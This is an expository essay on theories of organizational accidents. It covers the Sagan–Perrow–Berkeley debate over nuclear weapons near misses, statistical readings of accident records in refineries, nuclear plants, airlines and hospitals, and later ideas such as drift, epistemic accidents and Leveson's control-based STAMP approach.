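Sagan's evidence is mixed, because the government sometimes learned from the incidents. After 1962, as Craig points out, American and Soviet officials set up direct lines of communication and tightened their command procedures. But during a brief nuclear alert in October 1973, when Israel was at war with its Arab neighbours, American commanders repeated some of the accident-prone operations of October 1962. Presidents and diplomats had lived through the Cuban missile crisis, whereas the officers who planned tests and flights often didn't know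 that anything had gone wrong.

Outside pressure could also force change. In the mid-1950s SAC planned to send its bombers to bases near the Soviet Union in a crisis, where a surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground. Civilian analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out the problem, but SAC officers resisted, fearing interference in their operations and embarrassment in front of Congress. The analysts then briefed senior Air Force leaders directly, after which SAC radically changed its plans. Although this was a weakness in war planning rather than an accident, it suggests that an organization can learn without a disaster if critics understand its work and can reach someone with power over it.

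Other research points to a less political cause of poor learning. In *On the Edge*, Alfred Marcus and Mary Nichols analysed two nuclear power facilities over several years. They found that how each organization distributed attention, knowledge and resources affected whether people recognized unusual events and how they interpreted them. They argue that organizations without enough of these in the right places can drift towards disaster, meaning that everyday practice gradually departs from the rules or assumptions that kept a system safe.

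An engineer with no time to read incident reports will miss warnings even if nobody punishes the people who file them. More staff could solve that problem but would not have helped at Malmstrom, where the information existed and somebody falsified it.

### The argument of 1994

Sagan's book started an open quarrel in the *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management*. Sagan had presented "high-reliability theory" as promising that good design and management could prevent accidents. In "A Strawman Speaks Up", La Porte objected that the Berkeley group had never promised this. Bourrier (1996), in *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants*, supports him on one point, writing that the group had deliberately chosen organizations where a "normal accident" was always possible.

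Perrow welcomed Sagan's book and accepted its additions as an extension of his own work. Princeton University Press quotes him from the journal as saying that Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity". Perrow later wrote that in the nuclear forces, safety had "lost out to group interests, production pressures, and 'macho' values". He saw this as another reason why accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems were inevitable.

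In his reply, "Toward a Political Theory of Organizational Reliability", Sagan defended the comparison and called for researchers to pay more attention to conflicts of interest inside hazardous organizations. In a rejoinder listed among Rochlin's publications as "False Dichotomies and Limits to Testing", La Porte and Rochlin rejected both the choice Sagan had offered between the theories and the idea that his evidence could decide it.

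La Porte's complaint about the wording was fair. Sagan's summary was stronger than most of what the Berkeley group had written, and the group had not studied SAC or called it highly reliable. But if the group's findings apply only to organizations that have already proved reliable, they give no reason to expect another organization to be safe, and Sagan needed a general claim to have anything to test.

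Perrow welcomed the political argument, but Hopkins objected in 1999 that adding interest groups and power to the theory replaces it instead of expanding it. Rivalry, blame and cover-ups occur in universities and shops as well as in nuclear forces. If they explain why SAC failed to learn, its failure is not evidence that complexity and tight coupling make accidents inevitable. Sagan could reply that these structural features determine how much harm poor learning does, since a missile force that hides its mistakes could start a war, while a shop that does so may lose money. This defence is reasonable, but it uses complexity and tight coupling to explain only the scale and speed of a failure, and ordinary politics to explain why nobody fixed its causes.

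### Luck or working defences?

The incidents did not settle the argument because both sides could accept the facts. Craig considers the near misses Sagan describes an effective refutation of high-reliability theory. He attributes the avoidance of war mainly to individual common sense, events outside the organizations and "simple dumb luck". But an organization that selects and trains its members well is supposed to produce people with common sense, so when such a person stops an accident, a Berkeley researcher may count that as the organization's success.

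A false alarm on 25 October 1962 shows how a near miss can be interpreted in two ways. A guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, which turned out to be a bear. The resulting alarm also sounded at an air base in Wisconsin, where it wrongly indicated that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official drove onto the runway to stop them. One could praise the official's initiative or worry that only a car kept the jets from taking off.

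| Incident | As evidence of working defences | As evidence of luck |
|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin alarm | An official recognized the error and acted | He reached the runway in time |
| False warning about Tampa | Officers did not retaliate on one report | They found the error only when no bomb exploded |
| Vandenberg test launch | A scheduled test caused no Soviet response | Nobody had considered how it might look |
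| Malmstrom missiles | Officers did not misuse their new power | Only their restraint prevented a launch |
| Thule crash | The bombs' design prevented a nuclear explosion | The plane missed the radar station |

Bayes's rule, a standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, shows why a list like this can leave people where they started. It states that

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × (probability of the evidence under one theory ÷ its probability under the other)

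Suppose a historian thinks the two theories are equally likely to be right about nuclear command. Suppose also that decades of records have a 95 per cent chance of containing alarming near misses if normal accident theory is right, and an 85 per cent chance if high-reliability theory is right, because even an excellent organization will have some failures for its defences to catch. If the historian then finds near misses in the archive, the odds in favour of normal accident theory rise from even to 0.95 ÷ 0.85, or about 1.12 to 1, so its probability increases only from 50 to 53 per cent.

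How each near miss ended is more informative. Suppose chance stops 60 per cent of near misses under normal accident theory but only 20 per cent under high-reliability theory, and planned defences stop the rest. A near miss that ended by chance then triples the odds in favour of normal accident theory (60 ÷ 20 = 3), while one that ended at a planned defence halves them (40 ÷ 80 = ½).

Suppose a historian attributes the Wisconsin, Vandenberg and Malmstrom outcomes in the table to chance and credits planned defences for Tampa and Thule. Starting from even odds, the invented figures give 3 × 3 × 3 × ½ × ½, or 6.75 to 1, in favour of normal accident theory, a probability of 87 per cent. But if the historian counts the official in the car on the Wisconsin runway as a working defence, the odds fall to 1.125 to 1 and the probability to 53 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how that one incident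 is classified. The calculation also exaggerates the strength of the evidence because it treats the incidents as independent, when four of the five happened in the same tense month.

Three questions would make the classification less arbitrary. The first is whether anyone had planned the defence before the incident. The design of the bombs at Thule was clearly a planned defence, while the absence of a Soviet reaction to the Vandenberg launch clearly was not. For the official in Wisconsin, the answer depends on whether stopping the pilots was part of his job and whether he had practised it. The second question is whether the outcome would have been the same if some trivial detail had been different, such as the distance he had to drive. The third is how many defences remained when the trouble stopped. An error caught by the first of five checks is routine, but one that gets through four of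 them suggests that the checks share a weakness.

Even careful classification cannot correct for incidents missing from the archive. An officer who corrects a wrong setting in ten seconds may never write a report, so successful defences leave fewer records than narrow escapes. In the example, suppose investigators hear of every near miss that ended by chance but only a third of those stopped by planned defences. A recorded chance escape would then multiply the odds by about 1.9 instead of 3, because such cases would fill much of the record under either theory. But if people hide the incidents that embarrass them most, as somebody tried to do at Malmstrom, the record will make the organization look safer than it was.

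### A forecast about new nuclear states

Sagan also predicted that countries that acquired nuclear weapons later would have a higher risk of accidents than the United States, partly because some would have little money for safety devices and because secret programmes escape public criticism. From the start, neighbouring rivals such as India and Pakistan would also have only minutes to check a warning.

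Their leaders might authorize local commanders in advance to fire if an attack destroyed the government. Saddam Hussein did this with chemical and biological weapons in the 1991 Gulf War, telling officers to launch them at Israel if they believed that Baghdad had suffered a nuclear attack. During that war, American bombs blew up an Iraqi ammunition bunker with such force that the Soviet and Israeli governments asked Washington whether it had used a nuclear weapon.

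Waltz was confident that new nuclear states would look after their weapons because they had "every incentive to do so". Sagan answered that a state's organizations do not necessarily do what would be rational for the state. In 2003 he said the new nuclear states' clean record was probably "only the lull before the storm". More than twenty years later, none of them has had an accidental nuclear explosion.

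That record is weaker evidence against Sagan's argument than it first appears. He expected the dangers to remain mostly dormant until countries deployed fully assembled weapons, and he advised the United States and Russia to imitate new nuclear states that kept their warheads apart from their missiles. Separate storage gives people time to discover a mistake before anyone can launch a weapon. A country that stores its arsenal this way has loosened the coupling, as Perrow recommended, so years without an accident there do not count against normal accident theory.

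## Accident records as evidence: refineries, nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals

Sagan looked for evidence in near misses, but the absence of any accidental nuclear explosion is also evidence, and a short calculation shows how strong it is.

### What a clean record can rule out

If an accident has the same probability *p* in every year, independently of other years, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The higher *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes, and statisticians often reject any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5 per cent likely. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives approximately

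*p* = 3 ÷ *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate.

Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without an accidental nuclear detonation, so the upper bound on the annual rate is 3 ÷ 81, or 3.7 per cent. At that rate, an accidental detonation would be more likely than not within the next 19 years. But the record also fits a rate of one in a million a year, so people who disagree enormously about the danger can all accept it.

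Diablo Canyon has run for 41 years without a meltdown, but that record rules out only meltdown rates above about 7 per cent a year, which is far higher than most opponents of nuclear power would suggest.

These calculations treat each year as one trial, but a trial could also be one weapon or one country in one year. The choice makes no difference for the world as a whole, because a smaller chance per weapon applies to more weapons, but it does matter for a particular country. If an average of 30,000 weapons existed each year, the record covers about 2.4 million weapon-years, and a country with 150 weapons has an upper bound of about 0.02 per cent a year. But the nuclear states have had their weapons for roughly 500 years between them, so counting by country gives the same country a bound of 0.6 per cent, about thirty times as high.

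It makes sense to count weapons if the danger comes from mishaps to individual bombs, and countries if it comes from how each country designs and handles its arsenal. Either way, the trials are not fully independent. A thousand bombs of one design share any design error, so for that danger they are closer to one trial than to a thousand. Strategic Air Command stopped its routine flights with nuclear-armed bombers in 1968, so the years without an accidental nuclear explosion before then were a harder test than the years since.

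Industries that have had some accidents allow better comparisons, because researchers can ask which plants or companies had more of them.

### Refineries

Frederick Wolf tried to run the independent test that Perrow had called for. He studied a single industry, where the hazards are similar from site to site. In *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he notes that the theory had been tested very few times since 1984.

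*Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) covers 70 American refineries between 1993 and 1997. Wolf treated a refinery's resources as a factor in coupling, since a plant with little money or staff to spare has little slack. He measured reliability by counting accidental releases of hazardous substances that were large enough to report, and found a statistically significant relationship between resources and releases (*p* = 0.01).

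The title claims too much, because a refinery short of money may also replace worn pipes late, which can cause leaks without any unexpected interaction. Perrow would call most of these leaks component failures, which his theory is not meant to predict. Wolf also concluded that tight coupling may result from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. If budget cuts can tighten coupling, managers can loosen it by spending more, which is closer to the Berkeley view than to Perrow's.

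Perrow's distinctive prediction is that complexity and tight coupling together cause more accidents than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose that refineries with neither property average two releases a year and refineries with only one of them average three. If the effects added up, refineries with both would average four. Perrow would expect a good deal more, which statisticians call an interaction. Wolf and Sampson measured complexity and coupling directly in a 2007 follow-up and reported an interaction of this kind. Their finding is the most direct statistical support for the theory, though it comes from one industry.

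Few others have tried, partly because the concepts are hard to measure. Sammarco (2005), in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, notes the criticism that the theory has imprecise definitions and no criteria for quantifying complexity. After computer-related accidents killed and injured miners, he tried to restate the theory in engineering terms for the American institute that researches workplace safety.

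### Nuclear plants

Engineers usually estimate the risk of a reactor accident by listing the ways a plant could fail and giving each a probability. The estimate depends on whether they have thought of every important way, and Perrow doubted they could. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, used past accidents instead. They collected 174 accidents between 1946 and 2014, at sites from uranium mines to power stations, that had killed someone or destroyed at least $50,000 in property. They measured the harm from each in 2013 dollars, counting clean-up, evacuation, lost output and $6 million for each death. For the main analysis they used only accidents that cost at least $20 million, because smaller ones often go unreported.

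The number of these accidents per reactor fell from the 1970s onwards, dropped sharply after Chernobyl in 1986 and then levelled off. Wheatley and colleagues estimated the rate at 0.002 to 0.003 per reactor per year, or about one accident a year worldwide. The rate varied between regions by up to a factor of three. The median cost of an accident fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards.

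The most expensive accidents followed a different pattern. After 1980 the costs fit a Pareto distribution, a curve on which extreme values are much more common than on a bell curve. The share of accidents costing more than *x* million dollars is

(20 ÷ *x*)^0.55

| Cost of at least | Share of accidents above $20 million |
|---|---|
| $200 million | 28% |
| $2 billion | 8% |
| $20 billion | 2.2% |
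| $200 billion | 0.6% |

Nuclear accidents that cost ten times as much are only about three and a half times as rare, so a few disasters account for most of the total cost. Fukushima alone caused nearly 60 per cent of the damage in the database. The expected annual loss therefore depends mostly on how bad the worst possible accident is. It is about $1.5 billion if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the worst case would cost ten times as much.

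Radiation releases show a similar pattern. Chernobyl, Fukushima, Three Mile Island and a 1957 accident at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union each released far more radiation than one would expect from the smaller accidents. Wheatley and colleagues call these outliers "dragon-kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point, failures may cascade until nobody can control them. This resembles Perrow's account of tight coupling, but their statistical test rests on only 15 accidents.

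They also ask whether better safety measures suppressed small accidents but led to occasional larger ones. The data cannot settle this because, as they point out, plants may have begun reporting more small accidents after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median even if plants had become no safer. Perrow also attributed both Chernobyl and Fukushima to avoidable mistakes. Without those two, there would be much less evidence that disasters remained likely while ordinary accidents declined.

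Some nuclear experts object that the industry changes its plants after every serious accident, so past accidents are weak evidence about present reactors. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers find stable patterns in losses even though their customers also learn. They found almost no difference between the costs of accidents in the 1980s and those after 1990. With so few accidents, though, they could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

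Their best-known forecast is a 50 per cent chance of another accident as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. It assumes the higher accident rate and an even heavier tail for the largest losses. A rate of 0.0025 and the single curve above would instead give one such accident about every 150 years, or a 50 per cent chance in roughly a century. They acknowledge "tremendous estimation uncertainty". They also gave even odds of an accident as costly as Three Mile Island within ten years, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against their forecast.

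### Airlines

Perrow placed aircraft in the same quadrant as nuclear plants, yet flying has become safer. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one per 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025. At the earlier rate, the later period would have had about 49 fatal accidents instead of about 31. If the earlier rate is accurate, a drop this large would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

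A single year is much weaker evidence. There were eight fatal accidents in 2025, against a five-year average of six, but with an average of six, chance produces eight or more in about one year in four. Deaths on board rose to 394, twice the average, and two crashes accounted for 77 per cent of them. In one, a PSA Airlines jet approaching Washington, under the control of the air traffic service that the Berkeley group had studied, collided with an Army helicopter.

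In *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, Higgins credits much of the improvement in airline safety to practices like those the Berkeley researchers described. In 1997 American airlines, unions and government agencies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team and agreed not to compete on safety. Analysts study recorder data from ordinary flights to find, for example, runways where aircraft are starting to approach too fast. Staff can report problems anonymously and without punishment. But aircraft, navigation equipment and training also improved over the same years, so the safety record alone can't show how much the reporting system contributed.

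Comparing airlines in the same year avoids some of that difficulty. In 2025, African airlines had 7.86 accidents of all kinds per million flights, and North Asian airlines had 0.16. Airlines on the register of IATA's safety audit had 0.98, while the others had 2.55. IATA runs the audit, so it has an interest in the comparison, and airlines that can pass may also have newer aircraft and better airports. Turboprops had about four times as many accidents per flight as jets and were involved in five of Africa's seven accidents.

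Countries also differ in how much they learn from crashes. Between 2019 and 2023, governments completed only 63 per cent of accident reports as international rules require, and in Africa only 19 per cent. IATA's figures do not show that missing reports cause accidents. In poor countries, missing reports and accidents may have the same cause.

Most of the accidents in 2025 were tail strikes, landing-gear failures, runway excursions and damage on the ground. Airlines have clearly become better at preventing fatal crashes, but that record mostly concerns familiar hazards and provides little evidence about the baffling combinations of failures Perrow had in mind.

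### Hospitals

Hospitals have made the most deliberate attempt to copy high-reliability organizations, and they harm patients often enough for researchers to measure the effect of that attempt. They are difficult to place on Perrow's chart. Tamuz and Harrison (2006), in *Improving Patient Safety in Hospitals*, treat them as loosely coupled, while the Patient Safety Network, a website run by the US government's health-care research agency, describes them as tightly coupled. Each description may fit some parts of a hospital, since staff have little time to correct a mistake in an operating theatre and plenty in a rehabilitation ward.

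Tamuz and Harrison used the two theories to examine five common safety practices, including double-checking medicines. They drew on high-reliability theory to argue that a routine check can make staff less alert to risk, and on normal accident theory to argue that it can lead people to rely on each other to catch mistakes. They also point out that ordering medicines by computer makes the process more tightly coupled. A software mistake can reach many patients before anyone notices, whereas a badly written paper order usually affects one. Tamuz and Harrison did not measure accidents or show how often these possible side effects occur.

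*High reliability organizations and healthcare safety outcomes on patients and staff* (Morales, Hilton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies that tried to measure results. Of 3,305 records from 2016 to 2025, only eleven studies qualified. One of them, by Vogus and Iacobucci, surveyed 1,685 nurses and found that practices meant to enhance reliability were associated with fewer medication errors and patient falls. The result for falls is more convincing because a fall is harder to leave unreported. But the study covered only one point in time, and a ward with a good manager may have both better practices and fewer errors.

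Another of the eleven studies, *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions* (Randall, Slovensky and colleagues, 2021), examined whether hospitals that had adopted more of the programme did less harm. The researchers invited 95 children's hospitals and included 25 in their results. The overall reliability score had no clear relationship with serious harm, but higher safety culture scores were associated with lower odds of it. However, the researchers tested several scores against the same outcome. Even if none of the scores mattered, four independent tests would produce at least one "significant" result about 19 per cent of the time.

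Counts of reported errors can also mislead, because these programmes encourage staff to report more. Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 errors a year and staff report a fifth of them. If a programme reduces the errors to 800 but doubles the share reported, the official count rises from 200 to 320 even though the hospital has become safer.

Something like this may have happened in US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospitals. *A High-Reliability Organization Framework for Health Care* (Sculli, Pendley-Louis and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-year trial at one of them. Reports of minor events rose from 241 to 382 per 10,000 patients. Reports of close calls that could have caused severe harm fell from 104 to 42, and the rate of serious harm did not change significantly. Morales and colleagues include the lack of significant change in their table but later cite the trial as finding a reduction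 in serious harm.

The largest hospital programmes give conflicting results. Lyren and colleagues followed 32 children's hospitals for three years and found that serious safety events fell by 32 per cent, from 0.77 to 0.52 per 10,000 patient-days. The study had no comparison group, so improvements across all hospitals could explain some of the change. Sawyer and colleagues compared 18 VA hospitals that adopted high-reliability principles early with 121 others. The early group reported more events and improved more on several measures of safety culture, but the two groups did not differ in serious events. Recorded adverse events rose slightly in the early group and fell in the others.

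Morales and colleagues suggest that better reporting caused that rise. They may be right, but if researchers read a fall in recorded harm as fewer accidents and a rise as better reporting, no result could show that the programme had failed. Independent checks of patients' records, made in the same way in every hospital, would avoid this problem.

Morales and colleagues conclude that the programmes are associated with better patient safety, but they did not assess the quality of the studies. Veazie, Peterson and Bourne reached a similar conclusion in *Implementing high-reliability organization principles into practice* (2020), but they rated the level of evidence as low and called for studies with control groups. *Examining the impact of implementing high-reliability organization principles on patient safety outcomes* (Fricke, Galligan and colleagues, 2025), a review for the government's research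 agency, included only two studies.

### Do fewer small accidents mean fewer disasters?

The limited evidence that complexity predicts accidents within an industry comes almost entirely from refineries. There is better evidence that organizations can lower their accident rates, at least for accidents common enough to count. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, yet the accident rate in Africa was about fifty times the rate in North Asia, and aircraft complexity cannot explain a difference that large. Differences in money, airports and regulation probably explain much of it, along with the airlines' own practices.

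Perrow's claim concerned rarer and more destructive accidents. The airlines' success bears on it only if the measures that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent disasters, and they don't always. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. Bill Hoyle, who had managed investigations at the US Chemical Safety Board and later advised the refinery workers' union, told Safety+Health in *A 'significant and disturbing trend'* that the refinery had a "very low injury rate" while its programme for preventing major accidents was in a shambles. Managers who judged the refinery by its minor injuries would have thought it safe.

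Measuring directly how often disasters happen takes too long. To show with 95 per cent confidence that reactors melt down less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, the industry would need about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. With the 388 reactors that Wheatley and colleagues counted, that would take 77 years, and any major change to the reactors in that time would weaken the test.

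## Attempts to reconcile or replace the two theories

Accident counts are unlikely to settle the argument soon, so several researchers have re-examined the theories. Some tried to combine them, while others looked for causes of disaster that both sides had neglected.

### Combining the two

In *Complexity, Tight–Coupling and Reliability*, Jos Rijpma (1997) kept the main ideas of both theories. He examined how Perrow's two properties, complexity and tight coupling, affect the Berkeley group's methods for staying reliable, and how those methods affect complexity and coupling.

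The effects can be good or bad. Keeping aircraft well apart loosens coupling, while a backup pump adds complexity. Training can even reduce complexity as Perrow defined it, which depends partly on whether people can make sense of an interaction in time. Operators who have learned that steam bubbles can push water into a pressurizer are less likely to misread a rising level.

Rijpma found that the theories sometimes conflicted and sometimes led to similar conclusions about particular accidents or common safety problems. He suggested that each side could learn from the other. Tamuz and Harrison later also drew on both theories, to look for side effects of hospital safety checks. This approach is useful to managers, who can look for the drawbacks of a backup and still install it. But listing helpful and harmful effects leaves open Perrow's main question of whether good management can make the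 most dangerous systems safe enough.

*Application of Theory of Action to Safety Management* (Bain, 1999) also called the theories complementary. It drew on Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied why well-meaning people often act in ways that defeat their own aims. For example, a manager may ask staff to report mistakes but react so irritably to each report that they stop. This explains poor learning without relying on the self-interest that Sagan emphasized. However, the explanation applies equally to schools and reactors, so it cannot show whether a reactor's structure makes accidents inevitable.

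Rijpma returned to the debate in 2003. Haavik, Antonsen and colleagues (2019), in *HRO and RE*, cite his two articles for the conclusion that the debate had faded out in deadlock. They attribute this to the participants' insistence on asking who was right, but note that the debate still inspired good research, including Sagan's book. Haavik also lists less flattering explanations from critics. Some authors may cite Perrow only to show that they know the literature, and researchers whose work is tied to business have a reason to advertise their differences.

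Many safety researchers have since taken up resilience engineering, the "RE" in the 2019 title. Its best-known advocate, Erik Hollnagel, argues that success and failure both come from people constantly adjusting their work to changing conditions. He therefore recommends studying ordinary work that goes well. Resilience engineers also ask how well people understand a system, whereas Perrow treated complexity mainly as a feature of the system itself. Hopkins objected that it was hard to see how their ideas differed from those of high-reliability researchers. Resilience engineers also share the Berkeley group's difficulty, since studying successful work cannot show how often the same adjustments end in disaster.

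### Different moments in a system's life

In 2009 Samir Shrivastava, Karan Sonpar and Federica Pazzaglia proposed that the two theories appear to conflict because they describe accidents at different points in time. At Three Mile Island, for example, the staff had weeks before the accident to repair the leaking relief valve and two days to reopen the feedwater valves. Careful organization of the kind the Berkeley group described would have helped them do so. Once the pumps stopped at 4 a.m., the operators faced the baffling combination of failures that Perrow described.

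Perrow replied that the theories needed to be applied rather than reconciled. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (2009), the rejoinder to his reply, summarizes his objections. He insisted that system accidents are inevitable whether or not staff follow high-reliability practices, and that high-reliability theory cannot explain these accidents. He also thought his analysis of air transport and chemical plants had shown that complexity and coupling do not depend on when one looks at a system.

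Perrow was right that timing does not remove the disagreement. His theory would be false if careful staff could always prevent faults from combining. If some combinations will get past even the most careful staff, he is right and the Berkeley practices only delay the accident. Shrivastava and colleagues explain why researchers who study different periods form different impressions, but they do not show which of these possibilities is true.

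His claim that coupling does not vary with time is less convincing. Haavik and colleagues point to Karl Weick's 1990 analysis of the worst accident in aviation history. Two Boeing 747s collided on a runway in Tenerife in 1977, killing 583 people. Both planes had been diverted there because of a bomb at another airport. Parked aircraft blocked the taxiway, so departing planes had to taxi along the runway, and fog then hid them from one another and the control tower. One crew was also close to its legal limit on working hours. The airport had become more complex and more tightly coupled in a single afternoon. Weick therefore treated both properties as changing with the situation, which suggests that people can sometimes reduce them in time to prevent an accident, for instance by delaying a departure.

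### Drift

Before Marcus and Nichols wrote about drift in their study of two nuclear power facilities, the British sociologist Barry Turner had described a similar process in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which came out six years earlier than Perrow's book. According to the article *Barry Turner*, he thought that disasters have an "incubation period", during which events that contradict people's beliefs about a hazard accumulate unnoticed, until a further event shows how far those beliefs are from reality.

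The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a process of this kind at NASA. Many people had blamed the *Challenger* accident on groupthink, the pressure to agree within a close-knit group, at the meeting the night before the launch. But Vaughan pointed out that 34 people took part and that some of them did not know one another, according to Roberto's *Why Catastrophic Organizational Failures Happen* (2008).

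In a 1996 book, Diane Vaughan traced the decision to launch Challenger to years of earlier decisions. Engineers had not expected hot gas to erode the O-rings, so when a shuttle returned safely with slight erosion, they treated it as an anomaly. After it happened again, they began to expect it. They then accepted more damage as it grew, partly because they believed the backup ring would hold. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She did not think the managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives, since they had largely followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk.

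The pattern recurred with *Columbia*. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's external tank during launch and punctured a wing. Hot gas entered the hole when the shuttle returned to the atmosphere two weeks later, and all seven astronauts died. Foam had been coming off shuttle tanks for two decades. Duane Deal, a retired general on the investigation board, wrote that the foam caused the accident and the organization allowed it to happen.

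Safe flights were weak evidence that the foam was harmless. NASA completed 87 missions between the two disasters. If the foam had a 1 per cent chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, NASA would still have had a 42 per cent chance of completing all 87. An engineer who became a little more confident after each landing could therefore become very confident that a serious danger was harmless.

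Vaughan studied an organization that slowly changed its idea of an acceptable risk. Scott Snook, an Army officer turned organizational scholar, studied an accident involving several units whose practices had gradually diverged without any of them noticing. On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were enforcing a ban on Iraqi flights there, and an AWACS radar plane was supposed to direct every allied aircraft in the zone. By then, everyday practice had departed from the rules in several ways.

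| Rule or plan | What had become normal | Effect that morning |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters search the zone by radar before other aircraft enter | Helicopters often went in first | The F-15 pilots did not expect friendly aircraft |
| Aircraft switch to a special identification code inside the zone | Helicopter crews kept the code they used outside it | The fighters' electronic query got no valid reply |
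| Aircraft in the zone share a radio frequency | Helicopters stayed on the frequency for aircraft in transit | The helicopter crews could not hear the fighters |
| The AWACS crew controls all aircraft | The crew paid little attention to helicopters | Nobody warned the fighter pilots |

The helicopters had been in the zone for about an hour when the F-15s arrived. The lead pilot picked them up on radar and reported the contact. An AWACS controller at first saw nothing and later confirmed a signal, but did not mention the helicopters, although the AWACS crew had been in contact with them that morning. The lead pilot flew past to identify them by eye. The Black Hawks carried extra fuel tanks on stubby wings, and he mistook them for Soviet-made Hind helicopters, which Iraq flew. His wingman said he could see two aircraft, and the lead pilot apparently took this as agreement that they were Hinds.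 Each pilot then fired a missile. The encounter lasted about eight minutes.

Snook explained this with his theory of practical drift. Planners write rules for the most dangerous situation, when units depend closely on one another. On most days the units hardly interact, so many of the rules seem pointless, and each unit adapts them to its own work. The adapted habits cause no trouble, and newcomers learn them as the normal way to do the job. Then an unusual situation brings the units together, and each expects the others to be following the original rules.

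Roberto reports that Snook could not decide whether the operation was tightly or loosely coupled, and concluded that it moved between the two. Snook kept Perrow's idea that an accident can result from an unforeseen interaction. He also complicated the Berkeley group's trust in frontline workers, because each local adjustment made sense to the people who made it.

Drift explains how an organization can become more dangerous while its safety record stays clean. It also suggests remedies, such as having units train together and regularly comparing the rules with what people do. But it is hard to tell harmful drift from sensible adaptation before an accident. Dulac and colleagues cite studies which found that even nuclear plant operators routinely modify their instructions, usually for good reasons. Most of these changes do not end in disaster. Vaughan and Snook began with disasters and worked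 backwards, so they could not show how often similar drift had done no harm. To find out, researchers would have to record the gap between rules and practice at many organizations and then wait to see which had accidents.

### When the engineers' knowledge is wrong

The concept of drift applies only when the original rules or assumptions were sound. The sociologist John Downer described accidents in which they were not. He calls an accident epistemic if it happens because engineers relied on a false belief that they had good reasons to hold at the time.

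His main case is Aloha Airlines Flight 243. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 was flying between two Hawaiian islands at 24,000 feet when about 18 feet of the cabin's roof and upper walls tore away. A flight attendant was swept out and died, but the pilots landed the plane.

The plane had made almost 90,000 flights, although Boeing had designed the model for 75,000. The fuselage stretched as the cabin pressure rose on each flight and relaxed as it fell. Glue and rivets held the overlapping metal panels together. In the damp, salty air the glue had failed and the metal had corroded, so the rivets carried more of the load and tiny cracks grew around many of them.

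Boeing's engineers knew that metal fatigue could cause cracks, so they put strips of metal inside the skin to stop a crack from spreading. A small flap was supposed to open instead and let the air out gently. On Flight 243, many small cracks along a row of rivets joined up, and the tear ran past the strips. Boeing had put a section of fuselage through 150,000 cycles of pressure, twice the planned number of flights, without producing such cracks. But the test compressed decades of flying into a much shorter time, so the glue had little chance to deteriorate.

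Downer distinguishes epistemic accidents from Perrow's normal accidents. A normal accident is a rare combination of failures, each of which engineers already understand, so it is unlikely to recur and teaches them little about their materials. But engineers learn something new from an epistemic accident, which can recur on every aircraft that shares the mistaken assumption that caused it. He expects epistemic accidents mainly in innovative designs, whether or not the designs are complex or tightly coupled.

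John Downer agrees with Perrow that some accidents are unavoidable, but he argues that this is because no test can reproduce every condition a machine will meet. Like the Berkeley researchers, he makes learning central, although the learning may require an accident first. This fits his view that airlines are safe because new designs closely resemble old ones.

Flight 243 fits Downer's definition only imperfectly. Boeing had known for years that the glue on its early 737s was unreliable and had told airlines to inspect the joints. Federal investigators blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage, and a passenger said afterwards that she had noticed a crack as she boarded. As at Three Mile Island, some of the necessary knowledge existed but did not reach the people who needed it in time. The engineers' false confidence in the metal strips fits the definition more closely, because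 better maintenance could have saved this aircraft without correcting that mistake.

### Safety as a problem of control

Leveson and colleagues thought that Perrow and the Berkeley group had talked past each other, partly because neither side clearly distinguished reliability from safety. Their more radical proposal was to bring in an approach from engineering and make the debate a "three-way conversation".

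The Mars Polar Lander had reliable parts but was unsafe, because its software, working exactly as specified, switched off the engines too early. A second copy of the software would have done the same.

People, too, can be reliable but unsafe, as the operators at Three Mile Island were when they followed their training and cut back the cooling water. Conversely, an operator who prevents an accident by ignoring a bad procedure has acted safely but, according to Dulac and colleagues, not reliably. They criticize high-reliability researchers for calling such behaviour reliable. Safety and reliability can also conflict. A navy could reduce landing accidents by flying only in perfect weather with its most experienced pilots, but it would then fail at its job of preparing crews for combat.

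A system can also be unsafe even when each of its departments is reliable. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Dulac and colleagues cite an analysis by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable had made decisions without knowing how those decisions would affect one another.

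Leveson's alternative, STAMP, treats accidents as failures of control instead of chains of broken parts. An analyst first identifies the conditions that must hold for the system to be safe, which Leveson calls constraints. For example, two aircraft must never come too close together, and a lander's engines must stay on until it touches the ground. The analyst then asks who or what enforces each constraint, from legislators and managers down to operators and automatic devices. Each controller needs enough information to know whether the constraint still holds. The lander's software registered a touchdown that had not happened, and the crew at Three Mile Island thought the core was covered with water, so both took the wrong action.

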